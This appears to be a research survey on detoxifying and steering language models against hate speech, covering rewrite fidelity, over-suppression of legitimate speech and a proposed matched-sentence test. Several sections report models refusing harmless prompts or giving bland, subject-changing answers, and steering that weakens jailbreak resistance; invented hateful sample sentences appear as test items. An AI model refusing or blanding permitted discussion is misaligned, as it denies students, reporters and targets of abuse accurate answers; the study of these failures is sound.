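The original contains no slurs or insults to remove. It may have looked toxic because it mentions rape and homosexuality. The prompt also tells the model to delete "politically sensitive material" while keeping the original viewpoint. These instructions conflict when the text is a complaint about refugee housing, because the viewpoint is itself politically sensitive.

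In another example from the same prompt, the source addresses "native trashing racists" and objects to their conclusions "about us", so the writer is apparently defending their own group. The model answer still mentions racists but doesn't show that the writer belongs to the group under attack.

Yu and colleagues used the prompt only for comparison. For their own model, they first discarded training pairs with a similarity below 0.5, because some rewrites had drifted too far from their sources. This filter removes the most obvious drift but, like any similarity score, can miss changes in stance.

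### When the claim itself is hateful

The Church example is a failure that a better rewrite could avoid. Other sentences have no good rewrite. Suppose a text makes n claims of equal weight, and h of them are hateful. A rewrite that contains no hateful claim can keep at most this share of the original:

(n − h) / n

The invented post "The council housed forty families without asking anyone, and refugees are unclean by nature" makes three claims: that the council housed forty families, that it asked nobody, and that refugees are unclean. A non-hateful rewrite can keep only the first two, so its fidelity cannot exceed two-thirds. For "Refugees are unclean by nature" alone, the limit is zero. A system that scores above zero on such a sentence has kept some of the hate or has earned points for something other than meaning.

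The problem is worse in real posts, where some claims matter more than others. If the writer opposes the housing decision because of the hateful belief, deleting the belief removes the reason and leaves the conclusion. A model may then supply a respectable reason, such as pressure on local schools, making the post more persuasive than the original. Yu et al. and Shao et al. both warn that people could use detoxification to hide harmful intent from moderators.

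Researchers disagree, mostly by implication, about what a system should do with such a sentence. Yuan and colleagues leave it out, suggesting that some texts cannot be repaired and noting that ParaDetox also skipped sentences that could not be cleaned without changing their meaning. Omitting these sentences is sensible for a dataset, but a deployed system still has to return something.

A model that refuses at least does not misrepresent the writer, but Yu and colleagues' joint score gives every refusal zero. When a sentence's only claim is hateful, this rule rewards a model for inventing a milder opinion.

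Attributing the claim to the writer keeps the most information, which a moderator or a historian may need. El-Haj excluded such attributions from AraDetox because they describe the post instead of rewriting it, and had the models try again. This makes sense for a tool that helps people rephrase their own posts, where "the writer claims" would be out of place, but less sense for a summariser, which describes the source in the third person anyway.

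El-Haj also warns that detoxification can weaken legitimate political speech and destroy evidence of abuse, and calls for human oversight. A tool that rewrites people's posts could therefore show the writer the new version before it appears and keep the original for moderators. A summariser can attribute the hateful claim to the writer and report the rest faithfully. The summary could read that the writer says the council housed forty families without asking anyone, objects to the decision, and makes a demeaning claim about refugees.

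## Tests on legitimate speech about the same topics

Most of the source texts in the rewriting experiments were toxic and needed changing. But people also write about hatred without expressing it, and a steering vector that weakens the word "parasites" in an insult may also weaken it in a news report about the insult. Toxicity scores can't reveal this over-suppression, because a text that loses a harsh word scores better.

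### Speech that resembles hate

At least seven kinds of legitimate text share words, topics or style with hate speech. The examples here are invented:

| Kind of speech | Example |
|---|---|
| Counterspeech | Calling refugees parasites is disgusting, and the council should say so. |
| Reporting | A man at Tuesday's meeting called the families "parasites". |
| History and scholarship | Propagandists compared refugees to parasites to make expulsion sound like hygiene. |
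| Testimony by a target | He called my daughter a parasite while she was waiting for the school bus. |
| Reclaimed words | We're the queer couple from number nine, and we've brought cake. |
| Dialect | She been living on this street. |
| Neutral mention of a group | The refugee families moved in on Monday. |

Deleting "those parasites" from the post about the council removes the hate and keeps the complaint. The news report, however, loses its main fact without the word "parasites", since readers learn only that a man said something about the families. The insult is also part of the claim in the history and the testimony, so deleting it changes what they report.

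A classifier or annotator who doesn't know how a community talks can mistake its reclaimed words and dialect for abuse, even when the text doesn't attack or quote anyone.

### Refusal, change of subject and blandness

Suppose a student asks why propagandists compared refugees to parasites. A steered model can fail to answer in three ways:

- Refusal: "I can't discuss offensive language about refugees."
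- Change of subject: "Many refugees settle in cities, where it is easier to find work."
- Blandness: "Some writers used strong language about newcomers, which reflected the concerns of the time."

A student who gets the refusal at least knows that something is missing. The bland answer is harder to recognize as a failure because it is fluent, polite and on topic. But it leaves out the charge of hatred, and its phrase "the concerns of the time" comes close to excusing the propaganda.

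Counting refusals misses answers that change the subject or are bland. A topic score may detect a change of subject, but to detect a bland answer, an evaluator has to check its claims and stance.

### The warning from 2021

Researchers found over-suppression in older detoxification methods several years ago. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four methods on GPT-2 Medium:

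- further training on non-toxic comments
- plug and play language models (PPLM), which repeatedly adjust the model's hidden states using the gradient of a toxicity classifier
- GeDi, which combines the model's word probabilities with those of a second, smaller model
- filtering, which generates ten continuations and keeps the least toxic

"Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices" measured perplexity on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English, on equivalent tweets in African-American English, and on tweets with identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets with identity terms. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the loss rose by ln 2.1 ≈ 0.74 per token on the White-aligned tweets and by ln 4.3 ≈ 1.46, about twice as much, on the tweets with identity terms.

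Stronger detoxification widened the perplexity gap between dialects. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high with strong GeDi. That last setting was extreme, and Xu and colleagues used a much weaker one in their main comparison because GeDi's default made perplexity nearly infinite.

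They also had the models continue the first halves of 100 tweets, 50 in each dialect, and asked crowdworkers to compare the results with those of the original GPT-2. All four methods made the text less toxic, but quality was lower for prompts in African-American English, and staying on topic suffered the most. Workers preferred GeDi's continuations for topicality half as often on these prompts as on the White-aligned ones.

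Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the damage came from training the methods on online comments and testing them on tweets, but they attribute the difference between groups to the toxicity labels. Annotators who don't know African-American English often misjudge it as toxic, and many toxic comments target minorities, so identity terms are overrepresented in text labeled toxic. A method trained on these labels also learns to avoid the dialect and the identity terms.

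PPLM is the closest of the four to activation steering. In the simplest version, a logistic-regression classifier reads the same activation h that the method changes. The log-probability that the text is harmless is log(1 − σ(w·h + b)), and its gradient is −σ(w·h + b)w. One step of size η therefore gives

h' = h − ησ(w·h + b)w

This is conditional steering, with the classifier's direction w as the steering vector and its toxicity estimate as the gate. The real method takes several steps and also tries to stay close to the model's original predictions, but the formula shows how bias in the toxicity estimate affects the strength of the steering. If the classifier rates a harmless sentence about a gay couple as 40% likely to be toxic and the same sentence about a straight couple as 5%, the first sentence gets eight times the push.

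Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found a similar cost in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They removed toxic documents from the training data, filtered the output, applied PPLM and combined these methods. The table shows the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25:

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
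| None | 87% | 44% |
| Strictest filter on training data | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% |
| All three | 8% | 1% |

The strictest training filter kept only 22% of the documents. Detoxification made the model worse at predicting text in general, and especially texts about marginalised groups and texts in their dialects. Welbl and colleagues identified the texts about these groups from Wikipedia metadata rather than by searching for identity terms, so the result doesn't depend on a short word list.

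They also found that after strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the classifier about texts that still had high toxicity scores. Lowering the scores further would then remove some text that people consider harmless.

None of the steering studies covered here repeats these comparisons, so whether steering causes the same harm is an open question. It may, because many steering methods learn from the same kind of labels. SCAR, for example, uses Perspective's scores, and AURA selects neurons with labelled Wikipedia comments. On the other hand, a vector built from matched pairs of sentences can cancel out the group and the dialect, and most of the models are larger and newer than GPT-2 Medium. A first test would only require measuring the perplexity of existing steered models on paired tweets like those Xu and colleagues used.

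In their survey of multilingual detoxification, Dan and colleagues conclude that current techniques can suppress legitimate dialect, identity-related expression and code-switching (mixing languages). They warn that models may drift towards generic, formal or English-like text in languages with little training data, and that editing activations across languages risks over-suppression. But their evidence on identity-related language comes mainly from papers published in 2021, including the two above, and they do not pool results across studies. The survey shows that researchers still take the problem seriously, but it does not measure how often steering suppresses legitimate speech.

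### Questions about slurs

Goyal and colleagues argue that detoxification should stop a model from producing toxic text without erasing what it knows about toxic language. To test directly for this over-suppression, they asked the chat version of Gemma-2-2B about the history of a swear word, why certain vulgar words can be harmful and why racial slurs are harmful. They steered only the tokens that activated a toxic feature, at strengths of 1 and 2, and read the answers themselves.

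They concluded that the steered model kept its knowledge. The main difference was that it censored or altered some toxic words, which they called the ideal outcome. That may be ideal for a general chatbot, but a historian or a court reporter often needs the exact word.

The published answers also become slightly blander with steering. When asked why the vulgar words and a slur are harmful, the unsteered model begins its answer with the statement that such words "can be deeply hurtful". At strength 2, it begins with the statement that they can have "a significant impact", which could be good or bad. But these are only the opening lines, and all four steered answers about racial slurs still give a specific reason for the harm: oppression in two, prejudice in one and power dynamics in one.

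Chance may explain some of these differences. The unsteered model should give the same answers in the comparisons for layer 10 and layer 20, since neither layer is steered. But the published table lists two different unsteered answers to the question about the swear word, and one of them discusses hurtful language without addressing the word's history. Either the model sampled its answers at random or the table contains an error. In both cases, a few answers are not enough evidence to establish a small effect.

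The researchers also tested toxicity and knowledge under different steering rules. They measured the chat model's toxicity under constant steering, which changes every token. This lowered the score by between 0.03 and 0.19, from a starting score of 0.31. For the knowledge questions, they used the much gentler per-token rule, which leaves most of an answer about slurs untouched. The results therefore don't show that a single setting both reduces toxicity and preserves knowledge in this model.

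Goyal and colleagues warn that others could use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) indiscriminately to suppress legitimate discourse, and recommend human review.

### Safe answers without a refusal

SafeSteer is meant to make a model's answers safe while keeping them on topic. Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues designed it for settings such as video games, where a character that keeps refusing to talk would spoil the game (*A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering*, 2025).

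For each category of harm, the method subtracts the mean activation of unsafe texts from that of safe texts, and adds a multiple of the difference at one attention layer. A variant first keeps only the half of the safe and unsafe pairs whose activations differ most. Ghosh and colleagues reason that a small difference may mean the model has not separated harm from content. But a large difference may equally mean that the two texts are about different topics, so this filter could favour mismatched pairs.

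They tested the method on unsafe questions from two datasets, CatQA and BeaverTails. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was unsafe, and a reward model, trained to predict human preferences, rated helpfulness and coherence. These are the results for the categories that include hate speech:

| Model and questions | Safe texts used for the vector | Unsafe answers | Helpfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
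| Llama 2 7B, CatQA | matched to the category | 80% → 65% | 0.66 → 0.28 | 2.21 → 2.12 |
| Llama 2 7B, CatQA | general instructions | 80% → 0% | 0.66 → 0.73 | 2.29 → 1.97 |
| Llama 3 8B, CatQA | matched to the category | 92.5% → 0% | 0.96 → 0.52 | 2.97 → 1.87 |
| Llama 3 8B, CatQA | general instructions | 92.5% → 0% | 1.01 → 1.22 | 2.95 → 2.73 |
| Llama 2 7B, BeaverTails | general safe texts | 57% → 32% | 0.47 → 0.28 | 2.28 → 2.14 |
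| Llama 3 8B, BeaverTails | general safe texts | 61% → 3% | 0.52 → 0.44 | 2.34 → 2.01 |

General instructions worked better than matched texts on CatQA. Ghosh and colleagues take this to mean that developers may not need to write closely matched safe texts. But all the test questions were unsafe, so the test could not detect the harm that mismatched texts are likely to do to answers to legitimate questions. A vector built from unsafe questions about hatred and general instructions about everyday tasks may point away from the whole subject of hatred. This helps with unsafe questions, but it could also worsen the answer to a student's question about propaganda.

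On hate-speech prompts from BeaverTails, steering made the answers of Llama 2 7B Chat safer. It also slightly raised their reward-model scores, from 3.29 to 3.46 for helpfulness and from 3.87 to 4.01 for coherence.

However, helpfulness does not measure whether an answer stays on topic, and the evidence that SafeSteer stays on topic comes mostly from examples. In one, a user asks for insults for someone who is pale, and the steered model suggests telling the person to get some sunlight, eat some food or get enough sleep. The answer is still about paleness, but it replaces insults with advice. This is a reasonable way to deflect a request for abuse, but if a teacher asked which insults newspapers once used for refugees, the same approach would produce a bland answer that hides the abuse.

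### Refusing harmless sentences

A vector related to prejudice can also make a model refuse unprejudiced text. In *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering*, Lu and Rimsky (2024) built vectors for gender, racial and religious bias from pairs of stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat toward bias rather than away from it, adding each vector to see whether the model would produce biased text.

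The prompts were openings such as "The woman worked as a" and "The Muslim man worked as a". With the bias vector added, the model refused all of them. The reason given in one refusal was that derogatory terms were inappropriate, although the prompt contained none. The unsteered model already refused the prompts about race and religion, so only the refusals on gender were new. Some over-suppression therefore came from the model's safety training rather than from steering.

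When Lu and Rimsky also subtracted a refusal vector, the model completed the sentences, sometimes with bias and sometimes after an apology. When they subtracted only the refusal vector, the model gave generic answers about doctors, lawyers and engineers.

Simple geometry does not easily explain these results. All the bias vectors had a negative cosine similarity with the refusal vector, so adding one moves the activation away from refusal at that layer. The model refused anyway, perhaps because later layers responded to the biased activation. If the geometry did predict behaviour, subtracting a bias vector would encourage refusals. For example, subtracting a bias vector of length 10 that has a cosine of −0.3 with the refusal direction moves the activation 3 units towards refusal. Whether or not the geometry predicts behaviour, researchers who steer a chat model against hate need to count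 its refusals on harmless text.

Lu and Rimsky also found that the gender and racial bias vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 in the chat model, much higher than in the base model. They suggest that safety training may group different kinds of bias together as topics to refuse. If so, a vector meant for racist language would also affect how the model writes about women.

### Steering away from needless refusals

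Steering can also reduce needless refusals. Navita Goyal (not Agam Goyal of *Breaking Bad Tokens*) and Daumé tested this in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) on four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The models often refuse requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play.

They judge steering by its specificity, meaning that it should change only what it is supposed to change, and they distinguish three kinds:

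- General specificity means keeping unrelated abilities, such as fluency and mathematics.
- Control specificity means keeping closely related behaviour, such as refusing requests that really are harmful.
- Robust specificity means keeping that related behaviour under unusual conditions, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

Of the twelve steering methods and benchmarks reviewed, eight tested some form of general specificity, two tested control specificity and none tested robust specificity. For hate speech, the related behaviour to protect would be legitimate discussion of the groups it targets. Detoxification studies usually check Wikipedia perplexity and MMLU scores, which measure only general specificity.

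One of the methods they tested, partial orthogonalisation, tries to protect related behaviour by design. It takes the direction f for needless refusals and removes the part that lies along the direction t for justified ones, where t has length one:

f' = f − (f·t)t

Ablating f' should then affect needless refusals and leave justified ones alone. These are the results for that method and for a difference of means in Llama 3.1 8B:

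| Measure | No steering | Difference of means | Partial orthogonalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests answered, PHTest | 84% | 92% | 93% |
| Harmless requests answered, ORBench | 43% | 58% | 100% |
| Safety on harmful requests | 97% | 93% | 94% |
| Safety on harmful requests with a jailbreak | 55% | 27% | 30% |

The model answered more of the harmless requests and remained almost as safe on plain harmful ones. Its general abilities hardly changed. The only large drop was in safety against jailbreaks, which fell by about half. Goyal and Daumé explain that jailbreaks make a harmful request look harmless in the model's activations, so a vector that makes the model more likely to answer harmless requests also makes it more likely to answer jailbreaks.

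These results are encouraging for legitimate speech because they show that steering can treat a harmful request differently from a harmless one that sounds similar. But the jailbreak results suggest that steering may fail to distinguish the two in unfamiliar forms of text. For example, a detoxification vector that leaves quotations in newspaper style intact might still damage testimony in dialect.

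The figures for answered requests also can't show whether a response changed the subject or was bland, because any response without a typical refusal phrase counts as a success.

### Side effects of steering against bias

Protecting one related behaviour still leaves others unchecked. In *STEERINGSAFETY*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested five steering methods on 17 datasets covering bias, hallucination, political views, moral judgement and other behaviour. They steered three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters towards one goal at a time and measured what else changed.

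Siu and colleagues used two tests of bias. The first was BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotyping, which they treat as implicit bias. For explicit bias, they asked the models whether they agreed with toxic statements from ToxiGen about groups. Even the best methods of steering against bias improved results by less than 20%. They suggest that the models already did well on these tests or that steering is less effective on subtle behaviour. In Qwen-2.5-7B with a gate, reducing implicit bias sometimes made explicit bias worse.

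Gates generally improved the balance between intended and unintended effects, but did poorly for bias. Siu and colleagues think this was because questions about bias look much like the ordinary instructions used to set the threshold, so the gate opened too often. Ordinary sentences about refugees could falsely trigger a gate against hate in the same way.

To summarise side effects, they use a measure called entanglement. With y for a model's score on a dataset before steering, y' for its score afterwards and n for the number of datasets outside the target:

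entanglement = √[(1/n) × sum of (y' − y)²]

Entanglement is useful for comparing methods, but it can hide severe damage in one area. If steering lowers the score on one of 16 datasets by 20 points and leaves the rest unchanged, entanglement is √(400/16) = 5 points. It is also 5 if every score changes by 5 points. A method that ruined historical writing about persecution but nothing else could therefore have a fairly low entanglement score, even if one of the datasets covered such writing.

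Two of the tests are relevant to stance. In one, the models choose between left-leaning and right-leaning opinions. Steering against a type of hallucination made Gemma-2-2B more left-leaning and Llama-3.1-8B more right-leaning, so a vector can shift a model's political opinions even when it is meant for something unrelated. In the other, called "sneaking", a model reframes an opinion, and the test measures whether it subtly changes the original stance. Steering Llama and Qwen to comply with harmful requests reduced sneaking. This doesn't show that steering in the opposite direction would increase it, but the test would be a good addition to any study of detoxification.

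### A test with matched sentences

A decisive experiment would use sets of sentences that share a group and most of their vocabulary but differ in what they do with it. An invented set might look like this:

| Type | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Hateful | Refugees are parasites, and the council should throw them out. |
| Quoting | A man said that refugees are parasites and that the council should throw them out. |
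| Opposing | Refugees are not parasites, and the council should not throw them out. |
| Neutral | Refugees are moving in, and the council should meet them on Monday. |

The model would rewrite each sentence at several steering strengths, including zero. Readers who didn't know the strength would judge whether each rewrite kept the topic, the claims and the stance. A good rewrite would keep all three, except for the hateful sentence, where it would remove the hate or attribute it to the writer.

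Invented results for two vectors show what the test would add:

| Vector | Hateful sentences made harmless | Quoting sentences kept | Opposing sentences kept | Neutral sentences kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 85% | 90% | 97% |
| B | 90% | 30% | 45% | 95% |

Vector B destroys most of the reporting and more than half of the opposition to hate, but the two vectors would score the same on a toxicity test and almost the same on a test of neutral mentions of refugees. It also helps to record how each rewrite failed, since an operator can detect refusals automatically but might never notice bland rewrites.

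The experiment needs several controls. Steering along a random direction of the same length would show how much damage comes from disturbing the model at all. A second set of sentences about a group that people rarely attack, such as accountants, would show whether refugees fare worse. With K(α) for the share of legitimate sentences kept at strength α:

extra loss = [K(0) − K(α)] for refugees − [K(0) − K(α)] for accountants

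If the share kept falls from 95% to 70% for refugees and from 95% to 88% for accountants, the extra loss for refugees is 25 − 7 = 18 percentage points. The comparison needs a measurement at strength zero because some models, like Llama 2 Chat, refuse harmless sentences even without steering.

About 400 independent sentences of each type would be enough for a reasonably precise result. If the model kept 90% of them, the margin of error at 95% confidence would be

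1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) ≈ 0.03

or 3 percentage points. Inserting 400 group names into one template would be much less informative, because the results would all depend on the same wording. The sentences should also differ from those used to build the vector, and some should be in dialect or use reclaimed words. The readers should include people who speak the dialect or belong to the group, since unfamiliar annotators caused part of the problem that Xu and colleagues found.

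Parts of this experiment already exist. HateCheck, which Dan and colleagues describe as functional tests for hate speech detectors, could supply English sentences, and its multilingual version covers ten languages. PHTest and ORBench supply harmless requests that look harmful, and the sneaking test checks for changes in stance. But none of the steering studies covered here combines these parts. None reports how often steering preserves topic, claim and stance in matched hateful, quoting, opposing and neutral texts, or how it affects reclaimed words and dialect compared with other text.
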